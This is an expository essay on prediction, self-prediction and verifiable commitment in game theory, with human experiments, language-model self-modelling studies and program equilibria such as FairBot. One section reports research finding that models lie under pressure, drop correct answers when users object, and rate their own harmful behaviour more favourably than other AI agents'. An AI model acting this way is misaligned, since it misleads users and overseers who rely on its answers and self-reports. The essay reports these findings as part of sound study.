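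Records from several settings can narrow the range of possible models. The range widens if the system's model may be slightly wrong even about the original setting. In the medical example, the system might believe that B's success rate in the new setting is up to 40 percentage points below A's, or up to 55 points if its model may contain small errors. If the system learns only that something has changed, the observer can't use the records to rule out any decision.

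These limits apply to an observer who wants proof, because he must allow for every model that fits his records, however contrived. He can still make a reasonable prediction if he has good reason to think that one model is more likely than another, perhaps because it is simpler or because he knows how engineers built the system.

### Players who study each other

An agent is harder to study if it is also studying the observer. In a repeated game, each player uses what she has learned to choose her next move, and this changes the behaviour that the other player is trying to learn.

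An agent can learn to predict another by observing it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players in a repeated game. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, updates them after every round, and always plays the best reply. If each initially gave some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy, they will learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

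For example, suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities they assign to the possible rounds, each one's best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both have a grain of truth. They will either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

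A suitable list is much harder to find for matching pennies. Suppose Ruth wins when the pennies match, Sam wins when they differ, and Ruth has a deterministic method of predicting Sam and matching him. If Sam knows her method, he can apply it to the same record of past rounds to work out her next choice, then play the opposite, so she can never learn to predict him. Sam's strategy is a simple variation on Ruth's, so if her list of his possible strategies includes such variations, it includes one she can't learn.

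Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize a general version of this conflict between predicting and optimizing, which John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005. For games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Players can learn to predict any strategy in the set.
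- The set includes simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy that uses chance, the set includes a deterministic one that only makes choices the original might reasonably have made.
- The set always includes a nearly best reply.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that rational players in Ruth and Sam's position would almost never solve the problem by tossing coins if their payoffs varied slightly at random. Suppose Ruth gets an extra cent whenever she plays heads. Heads and tails are then equally good for her only if she thinks Sam will play heads with a probability of exactly 49.75%. With any other estimate, one side is better and she has no reason to toss a coin. If the bonus can be any amount within a range, the chance that her estimate exactly equals the probability needed to make the two sides equally good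 is zero. The same is true for Sam, so neither of them tosses a coin. If they could predict each other's definite choices, whoever was about to lose would change sides. They must therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

### A set that contains its own best replies

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. Adding the missing replies one at a time doesn't work. If Ruth's best strategy isn't on Sam's list of strategies she might use, he can add it, but this changes his beliefs and perhaps his own best strategy. Ruth must then add his new strategy to her list, which may change her best strategy in turn.

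Leike and colleagues solve the problem with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with a probability above a given number, such as one half. The query can be about the program making it, or about other programs that use the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the true probability exactly equals the given number, in which case it may answer at random.

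This lets the oracle handle the diagonal step. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which output, 1 or 0, the program is more likely to produce, then outputs the other one. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time. The two outputs are then equally likely, so the oracle was allowed to answer at random. A prediction of 50% could come true for Askell's rebel in the same way.

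Leike and colleagues use the oracle to construct a set that contains every strategy an ordinary program can follow, as well as the best replies of players whose beliefs cover the whole set. No ordinary program can do everything the oracle does, though one can get closer and closer to the oracle's answers. It can never calculate how close it is. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical.

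Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supplied one. Nachbar's result doesn't rule out this solution because the set of strategies includes some that use chance and have no suitable deterministic substitute. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because payoffs in this theory can't vary by arbitrary amounts. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equally good.

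If Ruth and Sam reason this way and care mostly about the current round, they end up tossing nearly fair coins. Each has learned the other's odds, but after studying each other, both have a prediction gap of zero.

Players who don't know what game they are in may do worse. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ruth endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while Sam always plays heads. Ruth wins two rounds out of three. She could win every round by always playing heads, and Sam could win every round by playing the opposite of her pattern. But each began by believing that any change of routine would almost certainly mean losing forever, so neither tries one. Both accurately predict what they will see, but they never learn that they are wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

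Players can avoid this trap by using *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, each player picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability she assigns to it, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. Even then, players typically don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise, so they too could miss an exception like the one in the bookseller's program.

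### Agents that predict themselves

In Kalai and Lehrer's theory, a player learns about her opponent but doesn't treat her own choice as evidence of what he will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies software agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to revise its expectations of similar agents. It chooses as an evidential agent would, so it cooperates with a copy that it recognizes as similar.

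Meulemans and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem for these agents with an ideal prediction method that lets them reason about worlds containing other users of the same method. They prove that the agents' behaviour approaches a state in which each agent nearly maximizes its expected payoff given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

Before observing anything, the agents consider worlds with shorter descriptions more likely, so they expect some similarity between agents. Two agents that run the same 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two agents with unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a starting assumption, an agent's own strategy always carries some information about its environment, but they don't prove that it carries enough to affect a choice.

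## How well are people and software agents predicted in practice?

After talking for half an hour, strangers can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma somewhat better than chance. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) put 99 students who had never met into groups of three and let them talk for that long. The students knew they would then play the game with each of the other two, with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 or nothing, and they predicted what each would do. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy, so the students faced much the same task as the driver in the desert, but with less at stake.

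### Strangers who talk first

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments, reanalysed one by Jeannette Brosig (2002), then combined these four with the original and a study by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They didn't rely on the percentage of correct predictions, because that depends heavily on how many people cooperate. In their first experiment, for example, students who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, but chance would have given 74.5%.

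Instead, they used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that she expects it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means she can't tell them apart. The ratio limits how large the prediction gap can be but doesn't determine it.

| Experiment | Minutes of talk | Predictions | Odds ratio | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 | 394 | 2.58 | 0.23 |
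| Sparks and colleagues, first | 25 | 168 | 0.90 | None |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 30 | 167 | 2.19 | 0.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 10 to 20 | 283 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| All six combined | 10 to 30 | 1,368 | 2.19 | 0.19 |

For example, an odds ratio of 2.25 means a gap of 0.2 if players expect cooperation from 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, but a gap of only 0.1 if they expect it from 90% and 80%. Players tended to expect too much cooperation, so the true gap is probably somewhat below 0.19. The combined result is also uncertain, because the 95% range for the odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 3.57 and the experiments differed from each other by more than chance would explain.

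Even a gap of 0.1 is a hundred times what Newcomb's problem requires, but an evidential agent would first have to account for what she already knows about herself.

The prisoner's dilemma requires much more accurate prediction. If each player cooperates exactly when she expects the other to, cooperating is better under the 1993 experiment's payoffs only when players are over 50 percentage points more likely to expect cooperation from a cooperator than from a defector. The third experiment by Sparks and colleagues had the largest effect, but its payoffs required a gap of about 68 points if players recognized cooperators and defectors equally well.

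These figures leave out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, and including these players would have raised the accuracy estimates. A player who doesn't mind losing her partner's trust can therefore make herself very predictable by saying what she will do.

Conversation seems to help less when nobody knows that a game will follow. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, let groups of three students chat before surprising them with prisoner's dilemmas. The students couldn't predict each other's choices better than chance. Neither could people who watched the conversations on video and knew about the games. Viewers who didn't know about the games were the most accurate, but they did significantly better than chance only when judging speakers of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back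 and touching the hands or face, which other researchers had proposed as signs of a defector, did not predict defection.

The evidence on judging trustworthiness from faces alone is mixed. Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest that such judgements could become accurate even if faces reveal nothing at first. People who look trustworthy may get used to others trusting them and gradually become more trustworthy, so the prediction would partly cause the behaviour it predicts.

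### Machines that guess heads or tails

A predictor can do better against someone who makes the same kind of choice many times. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against visitors. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. That is only 3 percentage points better than guessing, but luck would almost never produce that lead over so many rounds.

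His colleague Claude Shannon built a simpler machine that used three facts about the last two rounds: whether the player won the earlier one, whether he then switched sides, and whether he won the later one. For each of the eight possible situations, the machine recorded whether the player had stayed or switched the last two times it occurred. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted he would do it again. Otherwise, it chose at random.

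Predicting whether someone will choose heads or tails works because people respond to winning and losing in habitual ways. Someone who has lost twice with heads, for instance, may nearly always try tails. People also avoid long runs because they don't look random. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have about a 77% chance of including at least four heads or four tails in a row, but people who invent a sequence of that length often leave such runs out.

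A player who knows Shannon's rule can beat his machine 75% of the time. After staying twice in one of the eight situations, he switches the next time it comes up and is certain to win. The machine's record for that situation is now mixed, so it guesses at random and he has an even chance. If he switches again, the machine will predict another switch, and he can win by staying. He therefore wins every other round for certain and half of the rest. This is a diagonal step, in which the player works out the machine's prediction and does the opposite, and the machine is simple enough for a patient person to do this with pencil and paper.

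### A thousand simulated people

Language models can use much richer information about a person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took other tests. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

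The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. Simulations of one individual are often called digital twins. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The information never included the person's answer to the question being predicted, and the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with it.

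| Method | Correct answers on the survey | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% | 67% |
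| Smaller model trained on other participants, given both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

People gave the same answer as before only 79.5% of the time. Some had changed their minds, while others had been unsure or had misread a question. A predictor can't learn from an interview how an unsure person will answer on a particular day, so it is fairer to compare the simulations with 79.5% than with 100%.

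A simulation could in principle predict people better than their own earlier answers do, though none of these simulations did. Suppose someone says yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, but a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 90% of the time, because its guess doesn't vary as her earlier answer does.

Simulation accuracy should be compared with a simple baseline as well as with people's own consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the best-known result of this research, that simulations from interviews reached 85% of people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample reaches 75% without distinguishing one person from another. The right-hand column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method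 closes. Interviews close half of it, and adding the survey answers brings this to two thirds. A standard statistical method that used no language model, but learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, did about as well.

Much of the interview was unnecessary. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, so the simulations relied far more on what people said than on how they said it.

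### The average person and this person

A simulation may predict a person's answers correctly because most people would give the same answers. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing their simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations that used only facts such as age and race agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Peng and colleagues had reported the same problem earlier. Simulations that used both the interview and the survey agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time, so their predictions reflected something about the individual.

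The results were different for economic games with real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from what the person did. The average error was 0.39 for random guesses, 0.28 for predicting the sample's average for everyone, and 0.29 for the simulations with the most information. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21 on average, so their choices were consistent enough to allow better predictions than the sample's average, but the simulations didn't provide them. The simulations tended to make the choice that earns the most money, which people did less often.

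A model trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it predicted the same answer for almost everyone. A single answer can have a lower average error than predicting the sample's mean for everyone, because the median minimizes that error. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the model could distinguish between people.

Two hours of questions about someone's life may be less useful for predicting her choice in a prisoner's dilemma than ten minutes of talking to her about the game. The students in the earlier experiments could ask each other what they intended to do. The part of a person's decision procedure that determines her choice in such a game might have little to do with her views on religion or politics, even if it depends on how much she trusts people.

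Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict human choices more generally by further training a language model, Llama 3.1, on a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. The model predicted choices in the test data well, and the researchers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of how people think.

Critics doubted that predicting behaviour was evidence that Centaur models cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if people hadn't produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur might have learned peculiarities of its training data.

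A predictor in Newcomb's problem can ignore the first criticism, since she only needs to match a choice. The second matters more to her, because a model that has learned participants' habits in familiar experiments could predict every familiar choice perfectly and still fail on a choice that no experiment resembles.

### Do language models predict themselves best?

Anyone with a copy of a language model can find out what it will do by running it. Researchers have asked the harder question of whether a model can predict what it would do without first doing it, and whether it can do so better than an outsider who has studied it.

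In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, framed as hypothetical questions. For instance, a model received the start of a number sequence and had to predict whether the next number it would have given was odd or even. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on kinds of task that hadn't appeared in training.

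| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time, little better than always naming the most common answer. The researchers then changed its behaviour through further training, without telling it about the change, and its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%). They concluded that the models had some access to their own tendencies that an outsider lacked. They suggested that a model might work out its answer internally and then report one property of it, which would explain why models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character.

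Llama 70B had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint or an objection from the user would change its answer. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about it 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4o was equally accurate when the answer changed and when it didn't, its prediction gap was 0.53. A gap that large would justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a model could predict that choice equally well.

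Similarity could also explain why a model predicts itself better than other models do, without any special access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. If they are right, a very similar model would predict a model almost as well as it predicts itself, much as Lewis thought a fellow prisoner could serve as a rough replica.

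Later experiments have mostly failed to find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an edit to a request would change what they did. One edit renamed the parameters of a short program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model Gemma misread the program in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 with the new ones. The researchers also trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on facts about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

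They also gave a stronger model three tools for reading the internal activity of the model it had to predict. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The tools often identified the relevant feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Complete access to an agent's workings may therefore be of little use to an observer who can't run the agent.

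Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, though in another pair, each model predicted itself better than the other did. The researchers scored each model by how much its predictions improved on a simple rule that ignores the particular question. When they added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, but both predicted that their answers would stay the same. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) similarly finds that models predict their own forecasts at most marginally better than another model's.

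### A theory of assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's predictions about itself are really about that model. They measured how 12 models and variants behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviors such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They then correlated the measured rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 means predicted and actual rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

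| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own estimate, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's estimate, from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its own estimate, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its estimate for capable AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
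| Other models' estimates of themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The most accurate of these predictions were made without consulting the model. As with the survey, much of the apparent knowledge of an individual is knowledge of the group it belongs to. A model also gave more flattering answers when asked about itself, estimating its own harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

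Other models' behaviour is a good basis for predicting a particular model only where models behave alike. Models mostly do badly in the same school subjects, so there is little to learn about any particular one. But in one test of how well models follow a company's policies while carrying out tasks, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to each model, and no prediction method achieved a correlation above 0.24. Blandfort and Pawar allowed for randomness in the measured rates, much as a retest does for people, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure. In long tasks, however, the models making predictions saw only the opening situation and had to guess the rest.

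Some evidence does favour using models' own reports to predict their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of each option when making choices. The weights the models later reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of one answer helps an outsider predict its answer to a related question more than another model's explanation of the same answer does. An observer may therefore learn more by asking a model why it made a choice than by asking what it would do in general.

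More capable models may be easier for outsiders to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used patterns in models' decisions in some settings to predict their decisions in others. This worked better for more capable models, whose behaviour was more consistent across settings.

### Rare and strategic choices

None of these experiments tested a rare, high-stakes choice by an agent who knew someone was predicting it and had a reason to care. The students in the prisoner's dilemmas had a motive to mislead each other, but only a few dollars at stake. The visitors who played Hagelbarger's machine knew it was predicting them, but they played many rounds and lost little by being wrong. People answering surveys gain nothing if a simulation predicts them incorrectly, and the language models had no stake in whether anyone predicted them correctly.

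Rare behaviour is hard to measure even when nobody is trying to hide it. An observer who watches 1,000 clerks handle a large sum and sees no theft can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would steal. She would still have little idea which clerks might do so.

When a person faces a choice only once, there is also no ceiling to compare a prediction with, because nobody can measure how consistent she is. If researchers offer the choice again two weeks later, she has had time to think about it and knows how it turned out the first time, so a different answer needn't mean that the first was random.

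Software avoids this problem, because researchers can restart the same program a thousand times with no memory of earlier runs and count how often it makes each choice. But they also have to reproduce the situation accurately. Gemma's error nearly vanished when two parameters were renamed, so a test that differs from the real situation in an equally small detail could give the wrong answer every time.

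## How can an agent make a commitment that others can check?

The students who announced that they would defect were easy to predict, because nobody gained by falsely announcing defection. A promise to cooperate is weaker evidence, because a student who plans to defect also has good reason to make one.

Schelling's house buyer faced the same problem, because his bet lowered the price only if the seller learned of it and believed it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also described two parachutists who land far apart in rough country and have to find each other. One has a radio that can send but not receive. He announces his position and says he will wait there. Since he cannot hear any objection, his partner has to do all the walking. But a man whose radio could also receive could make the same announcement and ignore every reply. If his partner suspects this, she may stay where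 she is and wait for him to come to her.

Proving a claim about one's own decision procedure is harder still. The passenger in the desert can tell the driver that he follows functional decision theory and will pay once he reaches the city. But a passenger who follows causal decision theory would say the same if he wanted a lift and was willing to lie. The driver can rely on the claim only if she has evidence that would be hard to produce if the passenger weren't going to pay.

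### Partly transparent people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered how good such evidence has to be. He compared *straightforward maximizers*, who always do what benefits them most, with *constrained maximizers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximizers would do better in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would cooperate with each other and with nobody else. If dispositions were completely hidden, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thought that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

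Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *q*, and he exploits her. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward one averages 1 + 4*rq*. Being constrained pays when

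*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*).

The ratio has to exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained, 2.5 if half the population is, and 6.5 if only a tenth is.

Cooperation requires both players to judge correctly, so being right about 70% of people isn't enough. If they judge independently, two constrained maximizers cooperate only 49% of the time, and the ratio is 49/30, or about 1.6. At 80% accuracy the ratio is 64/20, or 3.2, and being constrained is advantageous if more than about 30% of the population is constrained. The students who talked before playing were much less accurate. If they expected cooperation from 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, which is about as well as they could have done, the ratio would be only 0.9. Straightforward maximizers also have a reason to look constrained, and *q* rises as they get better at it.

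### Programs that read each other

A computer program can be far more transparent than a person. In a program game, each player submits a program to an umpire, who gives each program the other's text, runs both, and pays the players according to what the programs choose. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard, writing in the 1980s, with a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program needs its own text to make this comparison, but no text can contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. The program can instead store a template with a gap and rebuild its text by putting the template into the gap.

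If both players submit this copy-only program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the copy-only program defects and that player gets at most 1. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz named this *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by submitting a different program. The copy-only program meets Schelling's requirement because the other side can read the commitment before the game begins.

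Programs like this can also enforce unequal bargains. Suppose Ruth and Sam submit identical texts under which, if the texts match, Ruth defects half the time and Sam always cooperates. Ruth averages 4 and Sam 1.5, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect and leave them with at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each gets more than the other could hold them down to. But Sam would prefer a version that favours him, and if each player submits their own favourite, the texts differ and both programs defect. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, because nobody can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

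Two copy-only programs both defect if their texts differ at all, even by a space or a comment that the computer ignores. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that this also happens if one programmer writes in Python and the other in C++. Typing errors are more likely to cause a mismatch in longer programs. If two programmers type the same program from a printed page and each mistypes one character in 10,000, their texts match about 82% of the time for a program of 1,000 characters, about 14% of the time for 10,000 characters, and about once in 500 million attempts for 100,000. Computers can copy a file without such mistakes, but the players must first agree whose file to copy.

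Barasz and colleagues warn that programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would split into groups that refuse to cooperate with each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable program texts, but she would have to write it in advance. She also can't tell her program to accept every text that behaves the same way, because Rice's theorem shows that no program can always determine whether a text does.

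### Cooperation by proof

Each program could instead run the other and copy its choice. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can also be used to prove statements about programs, because any text can be encoded as a number.

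If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch reports that he and dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this question wrong at first.

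Both FairBots in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P* itself. The argument for cooperation has five steps:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first will find it and cooperate.
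3. Anyone with a proof that both cooperate can easily turn it into a proof about either one. So if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the texts of the programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable, then *P* is true." Suppose *L* is provable. Peano arithmetic can then also prove that *L* is provable, and combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*. But the theorem assumes that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true. This is *L* itself, so the argument has proved *L*. *L* is therefore provable, so *P* is true.

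FairBot succeeds because it looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. A trusting program instead looks for a proof that the other will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one. The same argument, with cooperation and defection exchanged, shows that two trusting programs both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when the trusting program meets FairBot and both have the same limit on proof length. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. The trusting program therefore gets 0 against FairBot and 1 against its own copy, even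 though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate, so a player who expects to meet PrudentBot has a reason to make her cooperation conditional. The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove anything, and FairBot would then cooperate even with an unconditional defector.

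A FairBot without a time limit might search forever. Critch studied a version that checks every proof up to a certain number of characters, and he proved a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. Two programs of this kind cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if different people wrote them in different ways. The limit grows with the length of the other program's text to allow for longer opponents. But even a modest limit makes the search impractical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters, too many for any computer to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what their programs would do instead of running them.

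It can be especially hard to prove that a program will cooperate if its cooperation depends on a search failing, because proving that a search fails sometimes takes more characters than the search covers. A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose that whenever a program's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters failed, there were a proof of up to *k* characters of what the program would do next. Take a program that searches those proofs for one showing that it will defect, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. By the supposition, there must then be a proof of up to *k* characters that it defects, but the search would have found that proof, which is a contradiction.

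Because of this, FairBot may defect against a program that was going to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one particular blacklisted program. This program will cooperate with FairBot, but to cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that the program's search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within FairBot's limit. A player who wants others to verify her commitment should therefore avoid rules of the form "cooperate unless you can prove something" if she can.

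### A small chance of cooperating first

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other player's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the result. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares this program with FairBot and related programs.

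When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a chance *e* of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. Every earlier program then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If *e* is one tenth, the chain has ten programs on average, and the chance that it has more than 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The chance that the chain never ends is zero if at least one player has a positive *e*, so Oesterheld's program also halts against a program that always simulates its opponent.

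If *e* is too large, a player can gain by defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*e* on average. This is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation when *e* is greater than 1/2.

A program can do better by randomizing. Suppose it cooperates with probability *c*, independently each time anyone runs it. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *x* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*, and the randomizing program gets an average of

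3*cx* + (1 − *c*)(1 + 4*x*) = 1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*c* − (1 − *e*)*c*^2.

When *c* is 1, this equals 3 and the slope of the curve is 1 − 3*e*. If *e* is more than 1/3, the slope is negative, so a program gains by cooperating slightly less than always. For example, if *e* is 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02. If *e* is 1/3 or less, the payoff rises all the way to *c* = 1, so always cooperating is best.

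A cleverer program can't get around this limit. It receives the same input whether Oesterheld's program is simulating it or the umpire is running it in the actual game, so it can't cooperate only in simulations. As long as its random choices in the two runs are independent, all that matters is how often it cooperates.

Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With these, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, and the limits for constant defection and for randomizing are the same. When the top payoff is 5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A program then gains by defecting occasionally while cooperating often enough that the other program usually cooperates.

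A smaller *e* reduces what Oesterheld's program loses against a program that always defects, where it gets 1 − *e* on average. But it also lengthens the chain of programs needed against its own copy, which averages 1/*e* programs, or 1,000 if *e* is 0.001.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra space | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
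|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Oesterheld's | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability *e* |

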